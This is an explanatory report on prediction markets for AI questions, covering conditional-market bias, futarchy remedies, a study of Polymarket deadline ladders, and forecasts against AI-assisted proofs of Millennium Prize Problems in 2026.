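- no announcement: 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.60), which is zero

The refund follows from the formula, without a separate rule. The trader pays nothing at the start, though the site would require a deposit of $33.65 to cover the possible loss. Hanson proves that, with three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only scoring rule under which a bet on A given B always leaves the probability of B unchanged.

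If the outcome that started at 12% turns out to be right and traders become certain of it, the sponsor loses 100 × ln(1 / 0.12), or $212. The sponsor can't lose more than that, however many people trade, because each trader in effect takes over the previous trader's position. A research group that wanted forecasts from a dozen AI experts could therefore know in advance the most it would have to pay.

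Hanson wanted one such program to cover every combination of a long list of questions. This doesn't raise the sponsor's expected cost, but it can make the calculation impossible. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combined outcomes, thirty have about a billion, and fifty have more than a million billion. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), Hanson put the limit for computers of the time at around thirty questions. Faster computers help little, because every extra question doubles the number of outcomes.

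The usual shortcut is a Bayes net, a map of which questions depend directly on which others. If thirty yes-or-no questions form a chain and each depends directly only on the one before, 59 probabilities describe the whole system instead of about a billion. AI questions rarely form chains. Chip exports affect model releases, releases affect both investment and regulation, and those two affect each other and the date of AGI. In a net with many links like these, exact prices can again take too long to compute. Approximate prices are risky for the sponsor because a trader who learns when they run too high or too low can repeatedly take money from the program that sets them. Hanson suggests limiting the sponsor's total loss by running several smaller programs, each with exact prices, and letting traders profit from the differences between them.

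Hanson and colleagues built markets of this type with funding from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes DAGGRE, which covered foreign events from September 2011 to May 2013 with about 100 questions at a time and 300 users a month. The team planned for its successor, SciCast, to have 1,000 questions on science and technology and 3,000 users.

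### A law that passes only when AI looks dangerous

A conditional forecast reflects both the effect of an action and what the action reveals about the world. Metaculus forecasters expected AGI two years later if three labs constrained capabilities. That gap may be the delay they expected the constraints to cause. But labs might also be more likely to hold back if AI were progressing alarmingly fast, which would bring the conditional date forward and make the gap smaller than the delay.

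In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) gives a real example from Manifold. Traders put the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone might well have led to nuclear war, but it might also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so likely to take other dangerous steps.

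The bias can be large enough to reverse the advice. Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of looking dangerous in 2028, and that a safety law would halve the risk of a major AI accident either way.

| In 2028, AI looks | Chance | Accident without the law | Accident with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Safe | 80% | 2% | 1% |

Congress passes the law in half of the cases where AI looks dangerous and never when it looks safe. In a conditional market that opens in 2026, the price of an accident given the law should be 15%, because the law passes only in the dangerous case. Without the law, the dangerous case has a weight of 10% and the safe case 80%, so the price should be

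(0.10 × 30 + 0.80 × 2) / 0.90 ≈ 5%

The correct answers to the market's questions are a 15% risk of an accident if Congress passes the law and 5% if it doesn't, so a newspaper could truthfully report that traders expect three times as many accidents with the law as without it. But the law would halve the risk, from 7.6% if Congress never passed it to 3.8% if Congress passed it whatever happened.

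The point is older than Dynomight's essays. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes an imaginary US election in which the choice of president has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, but the probability of an attack is 1/3 conditional on one candidate winning and 1/4 conditional on the other. The point matters most to supporters of futarchy, Hanson's proposal to let conditional prices guide decisions. Hanson's example, in his slides *Conditional Markets*, is comparing the chance of war if the US moves troops with the chance if it doesn't.

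### Letting the price decide, or a coin

The problem remains even if the market price makes the decision and politicians' private reasons no longer matter, as Dynomight shows in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The coin whose shares have the higher price is flipped. Its shares pay a dollar if it lands heads, and holders of shares in the other coin get refunds.

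Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for coin B if they expect to learn its type before the market closes. Someone who buys B at 80 cents gets a dollar if B is the heads coin. If B is the tails coin, its price collapses, the organisers flip coin A instead, and the buyer gets the 80 cents back. In the ideal case, buying B is profitable at any price below a dollar. Bailey ran this experiment on Manifold, revealing coin B's type a day before the close, and traders bid B far above A.

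Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't fix this in general. Two traders may agree about everything that would happen if the bet went ahead and disagree only about the cases that end in a refund. No payout rule can make them bid differently, because refunded trades pay the same whatever would have happened.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the coin result but thinks the bias is avoidable. It arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. Manifold's prices were correct once coin B's type was known. So the decision should use prices from just before it is made, and the organisers should announce the decision time in advance. If they might want to delay the decision, "wait" should be one of the options.

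This works in the example of the AI law. On the day before the vote, everyone can see whether AI looks dangerous. If it does, the prices are 15% with the law and 30% without it, and the market correctly favours the law. The bias returns if members of Congress have had a briefing that traders know nothing about. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* therefore suggests publishing what the decision-makers know or letting insiders trade. Letting insiders trade conflicts with the efforts of companies and exchanges to keep them out.

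Choosing at random removes the bias regardless of what anyone knows. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision. The coin flip doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, so the two prices would be 3.8% and 7.6%. A critic's reply to Dynomight, *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw*, led to a discussion of how to make the refunds less wasteful. One suggestion was to run 1,000 markets, announce that all except one randomly chosen market will refund their trades, and let people use the same money in all of them.

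No parliament will decide AI laws by coin flip, but Hanson proposes a milder version that randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that would otherwise have gone ahead. In the example, those rejected laws all come from the dangerous case, so the chance of an accident is 30% after a random rejection and 15% after the law passes. These are the right two probabilities to compare. But as a reader of Hanson's post pointed out, the market has to be conditional on a random rejection. If it is conditional only on the law not passing, the price stays near 5%, because random rejections are far outnumbered by cases where Congress never wanted the law.

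Hanson's remedies are practical for a company deciding on a product or a safety procedure, but they suit AGI questions poorly. Most AGI questions run for years, and governments and labs will act on information that nobody has today, which is the order of events Hanson warns against. If the conditional price rises after a law or pause becomes more likely, that is at best a reason to look for the cause.

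### When the money comes back

Conditional AI questions attract little trading, even compared with other AI markets. In May 2026, Manifold's plain question on AGI before 2028 had 305 traders and a volume of 150,000 mana, while its conditional question about extinction had 2 traders and 230 mana. Low expected rewards partly explain this. Suppose a trader is sure that a conditional price of 30 cents should be 50, but the condition has only a 5% chance of being met. The expected gain is 5% of 20 cents, or one cent a share. If the site holds the 30 cents for three years and returns them without interest, the trader gives up almost 5 cents in interest at 5% a year.

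When a market pays no interest on traders' money, a conditional price can also stay far too high because nobody earns enough by correcting it. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 2% chance if the condition comes true, and that the condition has a 40% chance. A trader who wants to earn 5% a year for three years should buy No only if the Yes price is above about 30 cents, because 60% of the time the trade is refunded and earns nothing. For an ordinary three-year contract with the same 2% chance, the threshold is about half that.

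Dividing the price of a contract on both events by the price of a contract on the condition gives a conditional probability without the need for refunds, but it magnifies small pricing errors. If the contract on both events trades at 1.5 cents and the one on the condition at 5 cents, the conditional probability is 30%. If the first price rises by one cent, the probability becomes 50%.

Conditions also add a way to dispute the outcome. When Greg Brockman talked about the AGI era in September, holders of Yes and No shares in the plain contracts had opposite interests in whether his remarks counted. In a market on unemployment after an AGI announcement, whichever side is losing wants the condition to have failed, because it would then get a refund. Holders of Yes would argue that Brockman had only given a personal opinion if unemployment stayed low for a year, and holders of No would argue the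 same if it passed 10%. The drafter can reduce this risk by settling the condition before anyone knows the result.

Collecting winnings after a catastrophe is hardest when the catastrophe is itself the condition. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several Manifold markets of this kind, such as "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?", where the leading answer was a slow takeover of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect, and if it doesn't, the condition fails, so no outcome can reward a correct answer. A commenter concluded that such markets are polls in which people with more mana get more votes.

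## A test of 338 deadline ladders: do prices say when as well as whether?

Many deadline ladders resolve within months, so researchers can check their prices in bulk. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined 338 ladders on Polymarket, made up of 1,551 contracts about geopolitical conflicts. It tested how much information the prices contain about when an event will happen, as opposed to whether it will. The same question matters for anyone who infers a release date from an AI ladder, although none of the 338 ladders concerns AI.

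### The Iran ladder a week before the strike

The US struck Iran on 28 February 2026. Polymarket had listed 63 contracts that year on whether the US would strike by a given date, and 25 were still trading a week before the strike. Traders then put the chance of a strike at 20% by 28 February, 63% by 31 March and 75% by 31 December.

Together, the two contracts show that traders thought a strike was likely in 2026, but not by the end of February. The first contract alone would have made a strike look unlikely. Dividing 20 by 75 gives 27%, the implied chance that a strike would come by the end of February if it came at all in 2026.

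Polymarket usually reports accuracy, counting a market as correct if its price was on the right side of 50%. In March 2025 it reported 90.4% accuracy one month before resolution. But 74% of its Yes/No markets resolve No, so a site that priced every contract at 1% would be 74% accurate and would miss every event. Fan and colleagues prefer recall, the share of contracts resolving Yes that were priced at 50% or more beforehand. Of the 25 Iran contracts, the seven with deadlines before the strike were all correctly priced below 50%, but ten of the 18 that resolved Yes were also below 50%, incorrectly. Accuracy was therefore 15 out of 25, or 60%, and recall was 8 out of 18, or 44%.

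The ladder's earlier prices look even worse. On 14 January the contract for 31 January reached 78%, but no strike came by that date. The contract for 28 February traded near 60% on 30 January, but had fallen to 7% by the day before the strike.

Most of that fall came from having less time left before the deadline. A 60% chance spread evenly over the 29 days to the deadline is a hazard rate of about 3.1% a day. If nothing else changes, the price should be 20% with a week left and 3% with a day left. The actual price was 20% with a week left but 7% with a day left, so traders thought a strike the next day was more likely than the January price implied. Nechepurenko's *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) makes the same kind of correction before treating a price movement as a sign of leaked information.

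### Splitting a forecast into whether and when

Fan and colleagues first adjust each ladder's prices with isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of prices that never falls as the deadline gets later. For example, if the prices for four successive deadlines are 20%, 45%, 41% and 60%, it replaces the middle two with their average, 43%.

The prices seldom needed much correction. A later deadline was more than two cents cheaper than an earlier one on only 0.6% of ladder-days, where a ladder-day is one ladder on one day. This is good evidence that traders keep ladders consistent when they pay attention. But the sample excludes contracts that nobody had traded in the previous three days, and such stale prices cause many of the contradictions in AI ladders. It also excludes wash trades, in which accounts trade back and forth without changing their positions. These made up 13.8% of the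 shares traded in the markets studied.

They then write each price as a product:

chance by a deadline = chance by the last deadline × chance by that deadline if it happens at all

For the February contract, this is 0.20 = 0.75 × 0.267. The first factor covers whether the event happens and the second covers when.

To score a forecast, the researchers take the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores zero, a forecast of 50% scores −1 bit, and one of 25% scores −2. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score splits exactly in the same way as the price. If the three Iran contracts were the whole ladder, the score would be

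log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.267, or −2.32 = −0.41 − 1.91

When the event doesn't happen by the last deadline, there is no date to score and only the whether part counts.

These scores mean little without a benchmark. For whether the event happens, Fan and colleagues use the base rate, which is how often the event happened in ladders of similar length about other conflicts. For when it happens, their benchmark keeps the market's price for the last deadline but assumes that, until then, an event that hasn't happened yet is equally likely to happen each day. In the Iran example, spreading a 75% chance this way over the 313 days to the end of December gives the first week only a 3% chance. The market gave that week 20%, so its timing scored 2.7 bits better than the benchmark's. By this standard the Iran ladder did well, even though a headline could describe the same price as "only 20% a week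 before".

### How much the prices contained about dates

Across 12,573 ladder-days, prices contained 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so timing made up about an eighth of the total. This means that on a typical day, prices gave the true answer on whether the event would happen about 19% more probability than the base rate did. For the date, prices improved on the benchmark by about 3%.

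The split slightly understates how much prices reveal about timing, because the average includes the two-thirds of ladder-days whose event never happened, for which the timing score is zero by definition. On the 4,192 ladder-days whose event did happen, prices contained 0.11 bits of information about the date, which is still a small amount.

Of the timing information, 96% came from days when the last deadline was priced at 50% or more. When it was priced below 20%, prices predicted the date less accurately than the benchmark did. Traders apparently have little reason to work out when an event would happen if they think it probably won't.

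The evidence that prices contain any timing information is weaker than the number of ladder-days suggests. The 338 ladders cover only 45 separate conflicts ("storylines"), and prices from the same conflict tend to be right or wrong together. After allowing for this, prices reduce the error about when an event happens by 9%, with a 95% interval from −7% to 26%, which includes zero. They reduce the error about whether it happens by 28%, with an interval from 23% to 37%.

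Two other comparisons give stronger evidence that prices contain information about timing. Prices reduced the error by 18% against a benchmark based on how quickly similar events usually happen, with an interval that excludes zero. But this benchmark placed dates worse than the constant hazard did, so it was easier to beat. In the ladders for 70 events that the researchers dated from news reports, prices beat the constant hazard by 23% on a squared-error score, with an interval from 15% to 32%. That interval is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if events in the same conflict were independent. Prices most likely contain some information about dates, but not much.

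### One day before the news

The researchers also looked at 208 events that nobody had publicly scheduled, such as strikes, ceasefires and diplomatic meetings. To time each event, they had an AI agent search the web at least twice for the first report that met the contract's rule. They dropped events whose times still differed by more than six hours. For comparison, they used 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, which publish the decision dates long in advance. In each case, they followed the most heavily traded contract that the event resolved Yes.

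| Time before the first report | Unscheduled events at 50% or more | Central-bank decisions at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |

For the unscheduled events, the share rose to 64% six hours before the report and to 78% one minute before it. Some of this late rise may come from earlier reports that the searches missed.

The lack of a schedule may not explain all of the gap between 56% and 100%, because central banks also usually hint at what they will decide, whereas a government planning an attack hides it. Low recall also doesn't prove that the prices were wrong. If every event had a 40% chance and every contract stood at 40%, the prices would be correct and recall would be zero.

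Prices varied widely by type of event. A day ahead, the median price was 97% for talks, meetings and calls, 76% for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 32% for military strikes and for ceasefires. Trading volume made no detectable difference to how early prices moved. This is mildly reassuring for AI markets, though even the less heavily traded contracts in this sample may have had more volume than many AI contracts.

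Prices also varied with the deadline. For 72 events with at least two deadlines trading the day before, the median price was 43% for the nearest deadline and 72% for the farthest.

Dates read directly from the prices tended to be far too late. For each of 50 events, the researchers looked at prices one day before the event and took the first deadline priced at 50% or more as the market's forecast date. In eight cases, no deadline was priced that high. In the other 42, the forecast date was a median of 18 days after the event, and only 11 were within three days of it.

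This result makes the forecasts look worse than they were, for two reasons. First, the method can only return a date that Polymarket listed, so if the deadlines are monthly and an event happens on the 10th, the forecast will be about three weeks late even when traders are sure of the week. Second, when an event comes as a surprise, even a correct forecast made the day before will look late. Suppose an event has a 3.4% chance of happening each day, the rate that the July prices implied for GPT-6 in September. The median date is then always about 20 days away, so a forecast made the day before the event will look 19 days late.

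Traders also sometimes expected events too early. Of 180 contracts that expired in the 90 days before one of these events, 35 had traded at 50% or more on at least one day and then resolved No.

### Who profits from the date

A trader's profit splits the same way as the score. Suppose someone bought Yes on a strike by 28 February for 20 cents when the December contract cost 75 cents.

| What happens | Profit | Part from whether | Part from when |
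|---|---|---|---|
| Strike by 28 February | +80 cents | +7 cents | +73 cents |
| Strike from 1 March to 31 December | −20 cents | +7 cents | −27 cents |
| No strike by 31 December | −20 cents | −20 cents | 0 |

Almost all of the 80 cents is a reward for getting the date right. In the hours before the strike, six new accounts made about $1.2 million, mostly on this contract. Nechepurenko's *ForesightFlow* (2026) reports that they bought some shares for as little as 10 cents.

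Fan and colleagues applied the split to 9.3 million trades by 491,000 accounts. Absolute gains and losses totaled $836 million for timing and $662 million for whether the event happened. A few traders seem to be good at timing. Among accounts that had traded in at least ten ladders, the researchers estimate that 7% to 11% were skilled at timing rather than lucky, while less than 2% were skilled at predicting whether the event would happen. Of the accounts that did well on the earlier half of the ladders, 22.5% did well again on the later half, compared with 9% of other accounts.

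But watching these accounts would not have improved forecasts. When the researchers predicted whether an event would happen within three days, adding what each group of accounts had bought in the previous 24 hours made the predictions slightly worse than using prices alone.

This suggests that timing profits often don't come from inside information. The skilled accounts posted standing offers for 62% of their volume, so many of them may simply have sold overpriced near-term contracts to impatient buyers. But the result doesn't rule out insiders. An insider's purchase raises the price, so adding the purchase to a model that already includes the price may not improve the model's predictions.

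### Reading a warning from the whole ladder

Suppose that on 21 February someone wanted to know the chance of a strike on Iran by 7 March. Of the three contracts above, the earliest to cover that whole period was the one for 31 March, priced at 63%, but it also covered more than three weeks after 7 March. Interpolating between the deadlines on either side of 7 March, assuming a constant hazard between them, gives 33%.

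Fan and colleagues compared the whole ladder with a single contract as warnings of an event within seven days. Such an event followed on 494 of the 12,573 ladder-days, or 3.9%. When they set each warning threshold low enough to flag half of those 494 days, 26.5% of the warnings from the whole ladder were correct, against 21.1% of those from the single contract. Each method correctly flagged 247 days, but the whole ladder gave about 690 false alarms and the single contract about 920.

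With a fixed threshold of 50%, the single contract flagged 43.5% of those days, and 24.1% of its warnings were correct. The whole ladder flagged only 18.8%, but 44.5% of its warnings were correct. A machine-learning model trained on other ladders did no better than the simple calculation, so readers can use a pocket calculator without losing accuracy. Readers who want to catch half of the events can still expect most warnings to be false.

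### From strikes to model releases

Applying any of these findings to AI is an inference, because Fan and colleagues studied one kind of question on one platform and left other kinds of events to future work.

Companies schedule model releases, whereas most geopolitical surprises have no schedule. Armies also schedule strikes, but contracts on strikes stood at a median of 32% the day before, so a schedule may not help traders unless enough of it becomes public. AI companies brief customers, run public tests and advertise what is coming, so traders can probably predict their releases better than strikes but less well than diplomatic meetings.

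Schedules also leak through trading. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions around OpenAI events, including bets on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that 13 accounts, all opened within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's browser, bet $309,486 on the launch date. If insiders usually act that late, their trades may make a ladder's prices accurate about dates in its last two days without making them more accurate months ahead.

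For AI releases, the date can also matter more than whether the event happens. Hardly anyone doubted that OpenAI would eventually release a successor to GPT-5, so readers mostly wanted to know the date, and geopolitical prices were weakest on dates. But those prices were most informative about dates when the event was likely, and release ladders often run to a deadline that traders expect the company to meet. Kalshi's ladder on OpenAI announcing AGI is less promising because the price for its last deadline was below 50% in spring 2026, in the range where the geopolitical ladders had almost no timing information.

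Two AI ladders give opposite results on the same score. In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's *Claude 5 released by…?* priced the release of Anthropic's next model at 6% by 31 May, 18% by 30 June and 81% by 30 September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, as GameStar's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports, and Struct's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 12 2026* then showed the 30 June contract at 100%. Traders were right to expect the model by the end of September, but they had given June only a 12% chance. A forecast with the same 81% total but no information about the date, which assumes a constant hazard, would have given June 24%, so the prices scored one bit worse.

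The GPT-6 ladder's gain was about as large as the Claude ladder's loss. In late July traders gave September a 42% chance, compared with 22% under a constant hazard with the same total probability, a gain of 0.9 bits. Each ladder was scored on a single day, and another day could have given a different score. The two examples mainly show how easy it would be to pick one that supports either conclusion.

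The only existing estimate for company announcements as a group comes from only five markets. Nechepurenko's *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) fitted a constant hazard to these corporate-disclosure markets and found that half of the events came within 4.5 days of the market opening, but almost any curve would have passed the test with so few markets. In the same study, a constant hazard clearly failed for regulatory decisions, because some were scheduled announcements that came within two days and others were deliberations that took one to six months. AI releases could easily be a similar mixture, with some markets opening after a company has hinted at a date and others opening a year ahead.

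Resolution rules can cause errors unrelated to foresight. Nechepurenko describes a $269 million contract on US forces entering Iran by 30 April. American special forces entered on 3 April, but traders doubted that the operation counted, and the price fell below one cent before the UMA oracle resolved the contract Yes on 9 April. The whether/when split would count that low price as a failure to foresee the event. Disputes over what counts as GPT-6 or as a public release could distort an AI test in the same way.

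A scientific breakthrough has no schedule before it happens, so traders can at best estimate a hazard rate, and the date should surprise them even if that estimate is good. Once a laboratory has a result and is choosing when to announce it, predicting the date becomes much more like predicting a product launch. Contracts on AI solving famous mathematical problems may therefore shift from the first situation to the second without any outsider noticing.

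Most of the data needed to test these ideas already exist. Fan and colleagues collected every trade on Polymarket up to 25 September 2026, including those on AI, and their method works on any question with several deadlines. A researcher would have to group the AI contracts into ladders, keep the ones that resolved No, and find the first public report of each release or discovery. They would also need to record whether the date was public, known only inside a company, or unknown to everyone. If traders learn about internal schedules, the timing gain should be larger for releases than for strikes and should appear mostly in the last few days. For discoveries, it should be close to zero until a result exists.

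The main obstacle is the small number of independent cases. A few companies account for most AI release ladders, and successive models from one company involve the same company habits, rumours and traders. If 45 conflicts were too few to rule out a timing gain of zero, half a dozen AI laboratories will be too few as well. Adding launches of phones, video games and other products with secret release dates would give a larger sample, as long as traders forecast them in roughly the same way.

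## AI and the Millennium Prize Problems: forecasts against what happened

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. AI then helped to solve two more within eleven weeks. In September OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Forecasters had been predicting when this milestone would happen for years, and most had expected it in the 2030s or later.

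### Forecasts before September

Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025. Manifold's version for 2035 was at 50% in February 2026, and its version for 2050 was at 84% in October 2025. Although the prices come from different months, they can be read as a single series of forecasts for successive deadlines.

| Period | Interval probability | Hazard per year |
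|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to the end of 2029 | 31 points | 8% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 19 points | 6% |
| 2035 to 2049 | 34 points | 7% |
| Later or never | 16 points | |

Traders gave AI roughly the same chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in each year of a 25-year period. That is a little odd, because the models were improving every few months and the problems were not getting harder, which should have raised the chance over time. Doubt about whether AI could ever solve one would lower it, since each year without a solution makes "never" more likely. The two effects may have cancelled out, or traders may have had no view about timing.

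In June 2026, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was a 26.5% chance before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. This fits the Manifold prices well, given that the Metaculus question is slightly stricter.

Two other Manifold markets are much less consistent. Both are titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, and both offered a range of 2025 to 2029. In July 2025 the first priced that range at 31% and the second at 55%. The first market refunds everyone if AI has not solved a problem by 2051, so its 31% is a conditional probability. Multiplying it by the 84% chance of a solution before 2050 gives about 26%, close to the plain contract's 31%. The 55% is the outlier. It should have been lower than the first market's price, because the second market uses the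 date of the peer-reviewed paper, while the first also accepts the date of a preprint, which normally comes earlier.

A trader could have bought 100 Yes shares in the first market for 31 mana and 100 No shares in the second for 45, a total of 76.

| When AI solves a problem | Yes in the first market | No in the second market | The pair pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint and journal paper both by the end of 2029 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
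| Preprint by the end of 2029, journal paper later | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Preprint between 2030 and 2050 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Not by the end of 2050 | 31 (refund) | 100 | 131 |

The guaranteed profit was 24 mana, though the trader's own purchases would have moved both prices. Each market had only about 50 traders, and nobody had closed the gap because the profit was in play money and would take several years to collect.

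The Metaculus forecast hardly responded to AI's progress. In January 2025 it gave a 39.3% chance before 2030. With a constant hazard rate and no news, that should have fallen to about 30% by June 2026 because less time remained. The actual figure that month, less than three months before OpenAI's announcement, was 26.5%, so forecasters had become slightly more pessimistic. There were only 14 to 17 of them, so one or two people could account for the change.

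Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were later still. In July 2025, the Metaculus median was April 2044, from 65 forecasters, according to the list of related questions beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). A separate Metaculus question with 21 forecasters had December 2059. Manifold's traders were more optimistic. In June 2026, CoinRithm listed their market on an AI program resolving the hypothesis before 2035 at 41.9%, compared with February's 50% for AI solving any of the six open problems by then. Together, these prices imply only about an 8% chance that AI would solve one of the other five but not Riemann, which many mathematicians considered the hardest. The broader question was probably priced too low, or its demanding rules were holding the price down.

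Some forecasters started from the historical rate of solutions. The creator of Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* counted one solution in 500 years of combined work on the problems, a rate of 1 in 500 per problem per year. For six problems over seven years, this gives 6 × 7 / 500, or about 8%. The calculation is sensible as long as the people who attempt the problems in future are much like those who attempted them in the past.

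In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster, calls this remark the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% by 2030. The median on the institute's LEAP panel was about 20% for both the experts and the superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Hassabis was wrong about which company would do it, but his date was only a few months off. This is only one good prediction, and chief executives make many, but the panel would have done better to give his remark more weight.

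### Two proofs in eleven weeks

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). They proved that a smooth fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language in which software can verify every logical step.

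Forecasters reacted to this and to OpenAI's release of more than 700 further mathematical results on 6 October. The Metaculus forecast for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s in July to a median of 2035 by mid-November. Superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis about a month before the proof.

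Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on 20 November and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid breaks down without any external force.

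The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier." The comparison is fair, but a median of 2035 still allows for an earlier result. With a constant hazard, it implies a chance of about 1% for the last seven weeks of 2026. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz allows for stale forecasts on Metaculus and puts the real expectation somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

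The public had some warning in August, when Anthropic said that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the hypothesis. People inside the company could have known much more. Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November, four days before the announcement. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Its biggest mistake, which it recognised afterwards, was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

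Traders then turned to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Within about a week, Kalshi's contract on a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. The contract on a resolution before 2027 was at 16%, with 37 days left. If the later contract is taken as 50%, the chance of a resolution during 2027, given none in 2026, was (50 − 16) / 84, or about 40%. The prices therefore implied that the daily chance of a resolution was roughly three times as high in the last weeks of 2026 as in 2027. Traders might have suspected that a company was about to announce something, but excitement is a simpler explanation. Mowshowitz thought that the old 5% was too low and that the jump was an overreaction.

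### Did an AI do it?

Neither proof automatically settles Manifold's Millennium questions, which require a peer-reviewed paper or "an officially accepted CMI submission". The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) does not accept submissions. If the phrase means a prize, publication still has to come first, because the institute considers only solutions that have already appeared in a suitable publication. In practice, then, both routes require journal publication. Neither proof had met that condition when it was announced, because OpenAI posted its own paper and Alpöge released only the Lean version of the Riemann proof.

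The harder condition is autonomy. People may prompt the model, but the AI has to produce the whole argument, and "no new mathematical insights may be added by people". The Yes side has a reasonable case for Navier–Stokes because, according to Daily Baltic, the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as subject experts. But TechSpot reports that OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper describes itself as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. Passing one AI's idea to another arguably doesn't add an insight, but choosing which ideas to pass on might.

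The case for crediting AI with the Riemann proof is much weaker. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude supplied key steps. The insight looks human, even though Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. One trader had argued on Manifold's 2035 question that the price should be 5% at most and that people working with AI would find a proof before AI alone did, which is what happened with Riemann.

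The 2035 question's rules have also changed. An earlier version, from July 2025, let people set up and train the system but not help it at all during the solution process. OpenAI's researchers would probably have failed that test. Prices from before and after the change are therefore for slightly different contracts.

The Metaculus question requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal, but its title doesn't define independence. The table compares the two proofs against several rules.

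| Question | Navier–Stokes | Riemann |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, AI solves a Millennium problem | Arguable, once a journal publishes it | Probably not autonomous |
| Metaculus, AI "operating independently" | Doubtful, and needs a journal | Probably not independent |
| Manifold, who proves Riemann by 2028 | | Collaboration, if a journal publishes it in time |
| Manifold, OpenAI proves Riemann first before 2027 | | No, because Anthropic's proof came first |
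| Kalshi, next Millennium Prize | Needs an award, and could be disputed as a disproof | Needs an award |

Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* could resolve to "no proof" even though software verified the theorem in a day. In February 2026 the market had no proof at 75%, human–AI collaboration at 20%, AI alone at 3% and human effort alone at 1.7%. Traders had correctly picked collaboration as the most likely way to a proof. But the rule requires publication in a prestigious journal, and "no proof" could still win if refereeing takes too long. Alpöge has said that a full written argument would be extremely long and that he has not yet mastered all the mathematics in it. Human effort alone also has a small chance of winning, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has a separate 940-page manuscript written without AI, though Masullo says it is far from ready.

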